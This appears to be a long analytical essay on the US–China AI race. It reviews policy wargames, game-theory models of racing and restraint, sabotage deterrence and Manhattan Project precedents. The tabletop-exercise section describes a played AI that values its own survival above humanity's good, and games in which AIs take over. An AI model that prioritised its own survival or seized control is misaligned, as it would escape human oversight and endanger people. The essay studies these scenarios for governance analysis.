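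In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" to the game, drawing on recent research about how to govern frontier AI. The study leaves out games that used it, but they could show how much of the failure is due to a lack of ideas. If governments in those games act sooner, players without the tree may not have known what to propose. If they are just as slow, the problem was more likely a lack of time or agreement.

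The rules also encourage espionage, since every team has a cyber power score and can act in secret. Real states have these abilities too, so this is less of a distortion. The fragility of agreements is harder to judge. A team must use one of its scarce actions to check whether others are complying, whereas a real government could have thousands of inspectors and analysts working on a treaty while the president worked on other things. But the rules can also make cheating too visible. In one online game, Alphabet's players broke an American-led agreement by researching AGI and then announced it. The game master thought a real company would have kept the research secret, but the rules didn't let the team hide it after assigning people to the work.

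The finding about military force depends heavily on how players think about losing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has a 10% chance of winning if it waits and a 20% chance if it attacks, and that a failed attack ruins everyone. A player who cares only about winning should attack. But suppose a real government values winning at 100, peaceful second place at 50 and a ruinous war at zero. Waiting is worth 55 (10% of 100 plus 90% of 50) and attacking is worth 20, so the government should wait unless it believes second place would be nearly as bad as ruin. People who argue that superintelligence would give its owner permanent dominance believe something like this, so losing states might use force in reality too. The games don't show how many leaders would agree with them.

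The approaching end of the game makes the problem worse, because play stops when radically transformative AI arrives and players don't have to live with the consequences of their decisions. A real country that bombed its rival in 2030 would still have to deal with its neighbours, trading partners and voters in 2031.

Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is very sensitive to who holds power in the United States. If so, the game's results depend a good deal on what sort of president the American team chooses to play. He also said that teams playing the US government can take safety seriously if they treat it as part of national security.

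### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, runs race games in which AI improves by default at the speed of the published scenario. The players decide how to respond, and someone also plays the AI. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, the teams' research decisions determine how quickly AI advances.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. About a dozen people took part, including players acting as a US president and a chief of staff, and one man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler rolled dice to find out what the AI valued, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. The dice produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had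 to choose. Adler acknowledges that a human player can't think of the plans a superintelligence would.

*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertised a more recent edition of the exercise with a later start date. Play begins in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee. The company's leadership and its safety team are separate roles, so they can disagree.

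A player in two of these exercises has published a short comparison of them. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", China was as worried and competent as the American government had been in the first, and it wanted to avoid both an AI takeover and American dominance. The other human actors behaved as the players expected their real counterparts to. China couldn't get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

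The player attributes the results to bargaining power. If talks failed in the first game, the United States would probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even Brazil, an economic partner, was afraid to support it against the Americans. In the second game, China could be ahead on safety and put everything into catching up on compute and still have nothing to offer a leader who didn't care about the risk.

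As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose each country values winning the race at 100, sharing the benefits after a pause at 60, and losing or an AI takeover at zero. If AI stays under control, the United States has an 80% chance of winning and China has 20%. Racing is worth at most 20 to China, so it prefers a pause however dangerous it thinks AI is. Racing is worth 80 to the United States if it ignores the danger, so it refuses to pause. It should accept a pause only if it thinks the chance of a takeover is above 25%, because racing is then worth less than 60. In this example, China's view of the danger affects the outcome only if it changes the American view.

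Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, thought China had been too timid and might do better by pressing for a deal early. China had little time because the game began about nine months before superintelligence. Several years earlier, it might have had more ways to make racing less attractive, or at least more time to persuade people in Washington.

This is one player's report of two games, and many things besides China's caution could explain why they ended differently. The player played each setup only once, and the AI's goals were chosen at random. The first game's least plausible assumption was that the American government badly wants a pause and knows how to get one. The game is some evidence that such a government could succeed, but not that the United States will have one. The player kept the other participants' names and roles secret under the meeting's rule, so readers can't tell whether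 the person playing China knew much about China.

Most published accounts of these exercises are by individual players, who write about the games they found interesting. A list of every game would show whether "Optimal China" was typical, if it recorded the starting conditions, who led, whether anyone proposed a pause and whether the pause held.

### An experiment on what players know about a rival's AI

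Neither of these games was a controlled experiment. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports one that CSIS researchers ran in early 2023 on a narrower question, whether it matters how much a government knows about the AI in its rival's armed forces and intelligence services. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national-security experience, and each took part in one of two tabletop exercises.

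They all played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS invented the countries to reduce the influence of players' opinions about China or Russia. It randomly split the players into two groups in separate rooms and gave both the same briefing on the crisis and the military balance. One group also learned how far Purple State had built AI into its national-security system. The other group knew that Purple State had such AI, but not how much it had or how it was used.

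Purple State made the same moves against every player, escalating whatever they did. In the first round there was only a crisis, and each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second round, Purple State fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in the allied country. In the third, it launched large-scale attacks on both countries, hit Green State's early-warning radars and satellites, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

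The two groups responded to the initial crisis in much the same way. Over 60% of the players in each group mixed several kinds of pressure. CSIS found no statistically significant difference in how forceful their choices were, which parts of the enemy's military networks they wanted to attack, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. The one significant difference came in the third round, when players who knew about Purple State's AI preferred limited strikes that left Purple State a way out. Those who didn't know hit harder, though still without nuclear weapons. They argued that a stronger blow would make up for what they didn't know and might end the fighting sooner.

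The experiment can't support CSIS's conclusion from the early rounds that AI doesn't pose risks on its own. Purple State had military AI in both groups, so the experiment compares players who knew about it with players who didn't. CSIS itself says future experiments should include a rival with no AI. The sample is also too small for a lack of significant differences to mean much. If half of all officials would choose a military response in one situation and 80% would in the other, an experiment with 15 players in each group would miss that difference more often than not.

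The positive result also calls for some caution. CSIS reports at least six comparisons. If AI knowledge made no difference and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one came out significant at the usual 5% threshold. The players also discussed the crisis in a few rooms before making their individual choices, so one persuasive person could have influenced everyone in the room.

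Still, people may well attack more forcefully when they don't understand a rival's AI. Players in RAND's "Cyber Surprise" also wanted to attack a Chinese AI whose abilities they couldn't establish. The discussions at CSIS suggest a reason. Players who understood the rival's system talked about confusing or slowing the part that helped its leaders decide, while those who didn't understand it preferred to destroy weapons such as missile launchers, whose function they could be sure of.

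According to one remark in the CSIS discussions, players who knew about the AI were reluctant to strike the large data hubs, because these often share sites with power and telecommunications equipment. They feared that civilian deaths would draw Purple State further into escalation. This concern is relevant to proposals to bomb a rival's data centres.

### Games as evidence

Gruetzemacher and colleagues use a classification by Bartels that sorts wargames by purpose. Games can be used to elicit how experts think a problem works, compare decisions under different conditions, look for new options, or judge players against a standard. CSIS compared conditions, so it was right to fix the rival's moves and limit the players' options. Intelligence Rising is mainly for teaching, and its designers wanted players to try unexpected things. That freedom makes the game more like real politics but makes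 two runs very hard to compare.

The players of Intelligence Rising were not a representative sample of government officials. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI. Most of the rest were for universities, students, training courses, think tanks and companies. The list of groups has no category for governments, though three games are listed under "other". Nearly half the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

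When people who worry about AI still race while playing a government, that doesn't necessarily show that less worried people would race too, because a player who expects governments to be reckless may play a reckless government for the sake of realism. The game would then measure what AI specialists believe about governments. The same is true of "Optimal China", in which the American players behaved as the group thought Americans would. Researchers who want to know what officials would do have to ask officials, preferably by having them play their own roles in the game.

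A facilitator can also change the outcome. When the US team nationalises a company, the facilitator decides whether the engineers stay, and near the end may decide how safe a new AI is, which can determine whether humanity survives. Facilitators handled these decisions somewhat differently and compared notes between games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators in the study also helped design the game and write the paper. Another race game, The Endgame, had about 40 players and only three rounds. One person resolving the actions of that many players has little time to consider each one. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* calls the game extremely interesting but underdeveloped, because its designer had to suit his audience and the time available.

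As in RAND's exercises, players don't bear the consequences of their choices. This probably makes them more willing to use force, but it may also make concessions too easy, since a player can give up half of a country's advantage without explaining it to Congress. Gruetzemacher told Axios that people in online games sometimes lose interest or answer emails while playing.

Counting outcomes across games gives a false impression of precision. Suppose that war broke out in 20 of 43 games. If the games were independent, the frequency would be 47%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. But they shared facilitators, rules and often a social circle. The figure would also measure only how often war occurs in Intelligence Rising, and nobody has shown that frequencies in these games match frequencies in the world. Showing this would require a record of predictions made before the event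 and precise enough to be proved wrong. Several years of play could provide one if facilitators wrote down what each game implied about the next year or two and somebody compared it with what happened.

Running a war game many times is becoming easier. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, describes a system that uses AI to help design, play and judge open-ended war games, and can respond to any move a player makes. A researcher could use something like it to play the same crisis hundreds of times. That would show how much the outcome depends on the starting conditions, but if the players were AI, the results would reflect how AI models simulate presidents.

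People who run games can fairly reply to much of this that they aren't trying to produce probabilities. *Snow Globe* recommends open-ended games for training, planning and helping people decide, because real life rarely follows rules set in advance. *Rehearsing the Future* argues that playing an ally or an adversary exposes blind spots. A game can do this even if its players are unrepresentative and its facilitator is biased, provided that someone can check afterwards whether the blind spots are real.

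"Optimal China" describes a game in which conventional missiles destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's compute, and Taiwan suddenly became more important. If the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan makes the chips for three more each month, a month's production adds 3%. If missiles destroy 60 units, the same production adds 7.5%. A strike on data centres would therefore make Taiwan's factories more valuable to both sides when war was most likely. This is true whether or not the game was realistic, and a planner who thought only about the strike itself could easily miss it.

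Repeated games can also reveal missing plans. If several groups playing Washington find that they have no way to check whether China is keeping to a pause, an official can ask whether the real government has one. Even without knowing how likely a pause is, the official can see that training inspectors would take years. The government may already have a plan that the players didn't know about, in which case they have lost only an afternoon.

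Gruetzemacher said in March 2025 that he wanted people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration, to play Intelligence Rising. He hoped it would persuade them that countries have to coordinate on AI development. If they did play, it would be more informative to record the choices they made before hearing his view of the lesson.

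## Strategic theory: when rivals race, hold back or strike first

Governments can end up racing even if all of them would prefer not to. Scholars of international relations explain this with the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analysed in a 1978 article. A state that arms to protect itself makes its rivals less safe, so they arm too, and all of them are worse off. The dilemma is most severe when states cannot tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

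This is very hard to do with AI. In RAND's "Cyber Surprise", American players wanted to attack a Chinese AI that had only repaired China's own networks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI often work identically, so arms inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel whose standards, such as distinct hardware, would make military AI recognisable. That would help less with a general model that a government could switch to military work overnight.

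The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple version of the nuclear arms race. A country loses 1 by building the weapons but can take 2 from its rival if it alone has them, for a net gain of 1. If both build, each loses 1, and if neither does, both stay at zero. Each country does better by building whatever the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one over cheating on the treaty in RAND's "The Corked Bottle". An AI race may be different, because the technology could also harm the country that builds it.

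### A worked example

Suppose two countries that are equally good at AI choose at the same time whether to race or hold back. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2.5 each on average |

If both race, each has an even chance of ending up with 4 or 1, which averages 2.5. But racing can also cause a catastrophe, such as an AI that nobody can control, which is worth −10 to both countries. The probability of a catastrophe is *p* if both race, *p*/2 if only one does, and zero if neither does. The expected payoffs are then:

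- both hold back: 3
- racing alone: 4(1 − *p*/2) − 10(*p*/2) = 4 − 7*p*
- being outrun: 1(1 − *p*/2) − 10(*p*/2) = 1 − 5.5*p*
- both race: 2.5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 2.5 − 12.5*p*

If the other country holds back, racing is better when 4 − 7*p* is more than 3, or when *p* is below 1/7 (14.3%). If the other country races, racing is better when 2.5 − 12.5*p* is more than 1 − 5.5*p*, or when *p* is below 3/14 (21.4%).

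Below 14.3%, racing is better for each country whatever the other does, so both race, although both would do better if both held back. Above 21.4%, holding back is better whatever the other does. Between the two thresholds, each country does best by matching the other, so joint racing and joint restraint are both stable.

Officials can only act on their own estimates of *p*. An official who puts the danger at 10% should advise racing even if she is certain that China would hold back. One who puts it at 18% should advise holding back if China will, and one who puts it at 30% should advise holding back whatever China does. Disagreement about the danger is therefore enough to produce opposite advice, even among officials who agree completely about what winning, losing and catastrophe are worth. The players in RAND's "Two Moonshots" disagreed about the payoffs instead, because they differed on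 how long a lead would last.

The evidence doesn't settle who is right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a 2023 review of the evidence that AI might seek power against human wishes. The review concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

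The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If Washington puts it at 10% and Beijing at 25%, the United States races and China holds back. China then still faces the danger created by the American project, however careful it is itself. Rendall and colleagues call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone.

In the middle range, a government also has to judge whether its rival will hold back. In this example, restraint is the better choice if the probability that the rival holds back is more than 3 − 14*p*. This threshold is 90% when the danger (*p*) is 15%, and falls to 20% when the danger is 20%.

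The results change a great deal if officials think losing would be terrible. Suppose being outrun is worth −5 instead of 1, because the winner would dominate the loser for good. A country whose rival is racing should then race too unless the danger is above 64%. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials might reason this way and accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

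The lower threshold stays at 14.3% because it compares racing alone with joint restraint, and the country isn't outrun in either case. So fear of losing makes a country much more worried that its rival will break a deal, but doesn't make it want to break a deal that the rival is keeping. Inspections are therefore most valuable to the governments that are most afraid of losing. If inspections raise such a government's confidence that its rival will keep the deal from 50% to 90%, the level of danger at which it should hold back falls from 39% to 19%. With the original payoffs, it falls only from 18% to 15%.

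Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the real situation resembles this middle range and call it a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer joint restraint but will race if they don't trust each other. They start from the assumptions behind calls for an American race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. They argue that if both are true, a race also makes war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely, so a state that cares most about survival should want to avoid one. I find this persuasive as a reply to people who think the winner will take everything. But someone who thinks the chance of losing control is 1% can accept both assumptions and still want to race.

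### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) generalizes this game. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and get a payoff of A, while the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one has a probability *x*, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* to reflect the extra danger, including misuse, uncontrolled AI and conflict between great powers.

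A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(A − B). If that gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, joint restraint and joint acceleration are each stable, although both countries are better off with restraint. For example, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 30%. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. Both countries race if *c* is 10, but if *c* is 20 they could hold back if each expected the other to do the same.

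In this model, no level of danger makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries bear the full cost as soon as one of them accelerates, so the other may as well accelerate too. In the worked example, by contrast, a second racer doubles the danger, so a country that is worried enough has a reason to hold back alone. Abraham and colleagues list their fixed cost as a simplification that future work could change. I think a second racer would add at least some danger, if only because it gives the first less time to be careful. But if it adds little, a country gains almost nothing by holding back alone, and its choice depends on whether it can trust its rival to hold back too.

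The second part of the study lets the countries choose a pace again and again until AGI arrives, which could happen in any round. Until then, they earn money from ordinary progress in AI. If each country must keep to one pace throughout, joint restraint is stable when

(*a* / (1 − *a*)) × [(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*] < C − F

where *a* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, C is what a country earns per round when both hold back, and F is what it earns by racing alone. With the numbers above and a cost of 10, the term in square brackets is 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, careful development has to earn only about 0.7 more per round than racing alone. At 50% it has to earn 6 more. An agreement would therefore be easier to keep while AGI still seems far away.

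Careful development probably wouldn't earn more than racing while the other country holds back, since a faster company can usually sell a better product sooner. Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can punish each other. Suppose both promise to hold back, but will race forever if either cheats. When AGI is distant, joint restraint then only has to be more profitable than joint racing, which is plausible if a race causes costly accidents. But a country can punish only the cheating it detects, so Abraham and colleagues think cooperation would need reliable ways to share information and verify promises.

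*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is gloomier. In its basic model of the United States and China, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. Root then adds AGI-related "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of striking first, and each makes the rivalry worse. In the other RAND study, repeated play can support restraint, so whether rivals learn to cooperate in these models depends a good deal on how the modeller sets up the game. Both studies find, however, that risks that accumulate over time and threaten both countries could make cooperation possible.

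Both models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, but an American president who wanted to hold back would first need a way to make several private companies slow down. Their model also assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards. If the governments disagree, one country can end up racing alone, as in the worked example, and officials within either government may disagree just as much.

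### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Restraint in these models depends on fear of a catastrophe or trust in the other side. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, propose a deterrent that needs less of both. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, no state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI because each knows its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks on the computers that train the model and, if those failed, bomb the data centre.

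In the worked example, racing alone is worth 4. Assume that a country whose project is sabotaged ends up with 2 because it has wasted its money, and that there is no danger of catastrophe. If the country puts the probability of sabotage at *s*, its expected payoff from racing is 4 − 2*s*, which is less than the 3 it gets from holding back when *s* is above one half. So the threat of sabotage can deter racing even if sabotage isn't certain. Unlike proposals that rely on shared fear of AI, the threat can also deter leaders who think warnings about AI are a hoax, provided they believe that China would attack.

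Under MAIM, a state must detect a forbidden project before it can act against it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A very large data centre is hard to hide, but satellite images can't show whether it is running a chatbot or training a superintelligence. Spies inside the laboratory might be able to find out. If spies have penetrated the laboratories as deeply as some reports claim, that poor security would make MAIM more stable.

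States would also need to know what they were forbidding. The clearest warning might be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. Rendall and colleagues think a rival that saw one would be especially likely to take drastic action. But laboratories already use AI for much of their research, and an explosion could begin as a gradual increase in AI's share of the work. A low threshold would make ordinary commercial research a reason for attack, while a high one might leave states only a few weeks to act before the project could defend itself.

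Mistakes would become likely if the arrangement lasted long enough. If each country had a 5% chance every year of mistaking an ordinary project for a forbidden one and sabotaging it, the chance of at least one mistaken attack over ten years would be about 64%. If one in ten such attacks led to war, the chance of a war starting this way during the decade would be nearly 10%, which is a large risk to accept for the sake of deterrence.

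Sabotage might also fail or escalate. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a programme. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, though they note that the United States did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. A threat that leaders might not carry out can still deter a rival, but it can also tempt the rival to test it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

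In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. They argue that capable states would threaten sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that the right stabilising measures could make those threats less dangerous. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates a new reason for war. It is a weaker answer to concerns about detection, because a state that can't tell what its rival is doing may attack too early or not at all. The argument also assumes that leaders would recognise the threat in time, whereas Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Their disbelief would make preventive war less likely, but it would also leave no one to enforce MAIM.

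Another difficulty for MAIM is that each state has good reasons to protect its own project. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, describes three ways to avert an attack on AGI development: make it unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the potential attacker. Hardening and hiding data centres makes an attack less likely to succeed, but MAIM works only if they remain vulnerable. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would protect the United States from accidents and terrorists as well as from China, but Chinese leaders could see it as preparation for a race they would no longer be able to stop. Retaliation is also difficult because a victim may never learn who corrupted its training run.

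How strongly a country would want to sabotage its rival depends on how bad it expects second place to be. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to each other even with AGI. To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its weapons in an operation it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a country that lost the race could still deter an invasion, and the payoff for being outrun in the worked example is closer to 1 than to −5. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

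Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders who don't accept Fearon's argument might still strike. Their beliefs about what AGI can do matter more to stability than its actual capabilities.

### Is there one race with a finish line?

The models above end when somebody develops AGI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, follows earlier work by colleagues at RAND and divides the competition into five races. In four of them, countries compete to develop AGI, to use AI throughout their economies, to have the rest of the world build on their technology, and to apply AI in their armed forces and intelligence agencies. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they have to avoid. A country can lead in one race and trail in another. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may concentrate on building frontier models while China concentrates on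 using them widely.

Jackson compares the push for AGI to a sprint and the years of using it to a marathon. He expects AI accidents to become routine, so the benefit that matters is what remains after subtracting the losses they cause. Suppose the first country to get AGI gains 100 a year from it but loses 40 a year to accidents. A more careful country gets AGI two years later and also gains 100 a year, but loses only 20. Eight years after the first country gets AGI, both have accumulated a net 480, and the careful country is ahead from then on.

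This is a good argument against treating AGI as a prize that a country wins on a single day. It doesn't refute the view that a two-year lead would be enough to stop the second country from ever catching up. Jackson considers futures in which AI brings large but not unlimited benefits, while an advocate of racing worries about a more extreme future.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments are making a "Regulation Sacrifice", giving up safety rules for a lead that won't last. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, but that figure is weak evidence for late 2026, when some general measures show a much larger gap. His broader point is that deregulating for speed is justified only if the lead lasts, the rules slow companies down considerably, and moving faster makes the country safer. People who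 argue for deregulation often defend only the second of these claims. At the 2025 Paris summit, for example, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

If there is a race, a faster one might be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is the long period before AGI, when neither side knows what the other can do and either could miscalculate. A quicker and more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is itself the danger, because it makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. If a slow race lasted ten years with a 5% chance of disaster each year, the total risk would be about 40%. A three-year race with a 10% annual chance would carry a total risk of 27%, so it would be safer even though each year was twice as dangerous. But if speed tripled the annual chance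 to 15%, the total would be about 39%, almost the same as in the slow race. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race to produce secrecy.

They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips. China's public conduct can't rule out a secret programme. But if they are right, and officials on both sides think the danger is in the middle range, racing by the US could cause the Chinese race that Americans fear. If officials think the danger is below that range, both countries have a reason to race anyway, and China may not have started yet.

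### The case for keeping a lead

Holding back works only if the other side does too, and neither the United States nor China has a proven way to check whether the other is doing so. A country with a wide lead, however, can be careful without first trusting its rival. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to spend extra time making AI safe, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. If it falls behind, someone else decides how careful to be, and he fears that an authoritarian government with superintelligence could stay in power permanently.

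A lead might even prevent a race. In the worked example, suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning if both countries race. Racing is then worth less to China, so it should give up once it thinks the danger is above about 10%, instead of 21.4%. If both governments believe the danger is 12%, two equal countries would race, but with a large American lead only the United States would race, and the danger would fall to 6%. In this example, the lead halves the chance of catastrophe without a treaty, inspections or trust, so the policy is worth taking seriously even for people who care only about safety.

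But China will stop racing only if it is willing to accept second place. If it values being outrun at −5, it keeps racing at a danger of 12% despite the poor odds, and it has more reason to attack American data centres. Advocates who tell the public that the winner will dominate the world give Beijing that reason. The United States could try to reassure China by promising it a share of the benefits, but China may not trust a promise from a country that is about to become unbeatable.

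Rendall and colleagues also warn that the United States might not win, that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home, and that a government with a lead might not use it to improve safety. They think the Trump administration, which wants "global AI dominance", shows little concern about aligning superintelligence with human goals. They would rather see Washington work on safety and share what it learns, since no country gains when its rival loses control of an AI. The United States could do this without giving up any lead it had, provided the safety methods didn't also make Chinese models much more capable.

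The plan is to negotiate once America is strongest, probably just before superintelligence, but in Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint is hardest to sustain when AGI could arrive in the next round. A leader that wanted a deal would do better to seek one early and decide in advance how many months of its lead to give up for safety.

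## Historical cases: how governments met earlier technologies

The United States has already had the kind of lead that Aschenbrenner wants it to negotiate from. It was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, and in 1946 it offered to put the technology under international control, but the offer failed. The atomic bomb, the later scare over Soviet missiles and the Cuban missile crisis are useful checks on AI scenarios, many of which assume that governments react fast, act as one and keep their secrets.

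### From a letter to a programme

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938, and physicists soon realised that it might make a bomb possible. The US Army and Navy gave no money to the scientists who approached them, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. The refugee physicist Leo Szilard then helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt to warn him that Germany seemed to be working on fission.

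According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's official history (Gosling 2010), Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in August 1939, but Roosevelt didn't hear about the letter until 11 October. He was noncommittal that day, changed his mind over breakfast the next morning, and appointed a small Uranium Committee. Its work led to a first outlay of $6,000. Enrico Fermi, who was running the most important experiment, thought a bomb was unlikely. For the first two years, university laboratories did most of the research with money from private foundations.

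In June 1940, as France was falling, the science administrator Vannevar Bush took less than ten minutes to get Roosevelt's approval for a national committee on defence research. Bush took over the uranium work, barred foreign-born scientists from the committee and stopped the publication of uranium research. But he still had no evidence that uranium would matter in the coming war. Two scientific reviews in 1941 disappointed him, because the reviewers expected no bomb before 1945 and could promise no immediate applications.

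A British report changed his mind in July 1941. A group of scientists codenamed the MAUD Committee had calculated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would produce an enormous explosion. The committee concluded that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb and that it could be ready in about two years. Bush and Roosevelt both respected the scientists. James Conant, Bush's deputy, had wanted to shelve the project until after the war, but in September he said that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first", according to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014).

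The MAUD scientists were too optimistic about when a bomb would be ready, and they dismissed plutonium, which fuelled one of the two bombs dropped on Japan. Their report had such an effect because it gave officials a definite plan that they could cost and check. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) similarly argues that once researchers understand AGI well enough to have a clear route to it, a huge state effort could greatly shorten the time needed. Before then, a president who wanted to spend $100 billion would have trouble knowing what to buy.

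On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush to find out whether an atomic bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without permission. The attack on Pearl Harbor two months later removed most of his caution. By March 1942 he was telling Bush that time was "very much of the essence". In May, Bush's advisers couldn't tell which of four methods of making bomb material would work, so they recommended pursuing all four.

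| Date | Step | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1939 | Roosevelt appoints the Uranium Committee | None yet |
| February 1940 | First government spending on uranium research | $6,000 |
| November 1941 | American scientists confirm that a bomb is feasible | Estimate of $50–100 million for separating uranium |
| Mid-1942 | The Army takes over construction | $54 million for the Army and about $30 million for research, planned for 1943 |
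| December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants | $500 million |
| End of the war | | About $2.2 billion spent |

Roosevelt approved full-scale plants more than three years after his first briefing and a little over one year after Pearl Harbor. Entering the war sped up the government's work considerably, although the MAUD report had already prompted it to act. Gosling writes that "no single decision created the American atomic bomb project." In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects a moment when it becomes clear that AGI is close, after which the US government takes charge. The bomb is a better precedent for AI 2027, in which the government becomes more involved with each shock. However, much of this happens within eight months of peacetime in AI 2027, far faster than under Roosevelt.

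The project wasn't very unified either. Its first Army chief delayed buying a site in Tennessee while the scientists pressed him to hurry, and nobody had the authority to settle such disputes. General Leslie Groves replaced him in September 1942 and within two days acted to obtain the site. That autumn, Groves and the supervising committee discovered that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist, was building an experimental reactor under a sports stand in the middle of Chicago without having told them. It took them several days to conclude that it posed little danger. The episode is a reason to doubt that a government takeover would make AI safer, since Compton was already working for the government, in wartime.

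### Secrecy and the German bomb

More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, yet Harry Truman had to be briefed on it after he became president in 1945, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). Gosling considers the secrecy beneficial despite its drawbacks, because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics.

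Secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* notes that British discussions of the report probably first alerted Soviet intelligence to the bomb programme, and spies later got inside the Manhattan Project. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, rival AI teams would stay close behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) includes his work in a review of 43 studies. If Ord is right, a government can't count on a long lead just before AGI for its safety research. A secret AI project could also end up hidden from Congress even though China has access to its files.

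The Americans knew little about the German nuclear programme. They knew that Germans had discovered fission, and that much of a leading Berlin institute had been working on uranium since spring 1940. From this they could tell that Germany had the ability and the interest, but not how far it had got. Germany was hardly nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Its government never formed a coherent strategy and, according to the Nuclear Museum, gave the work little support. The Allies continued to fear a German bomb until 1944, when an intelligence mission called ALSOS dispelled their fears.

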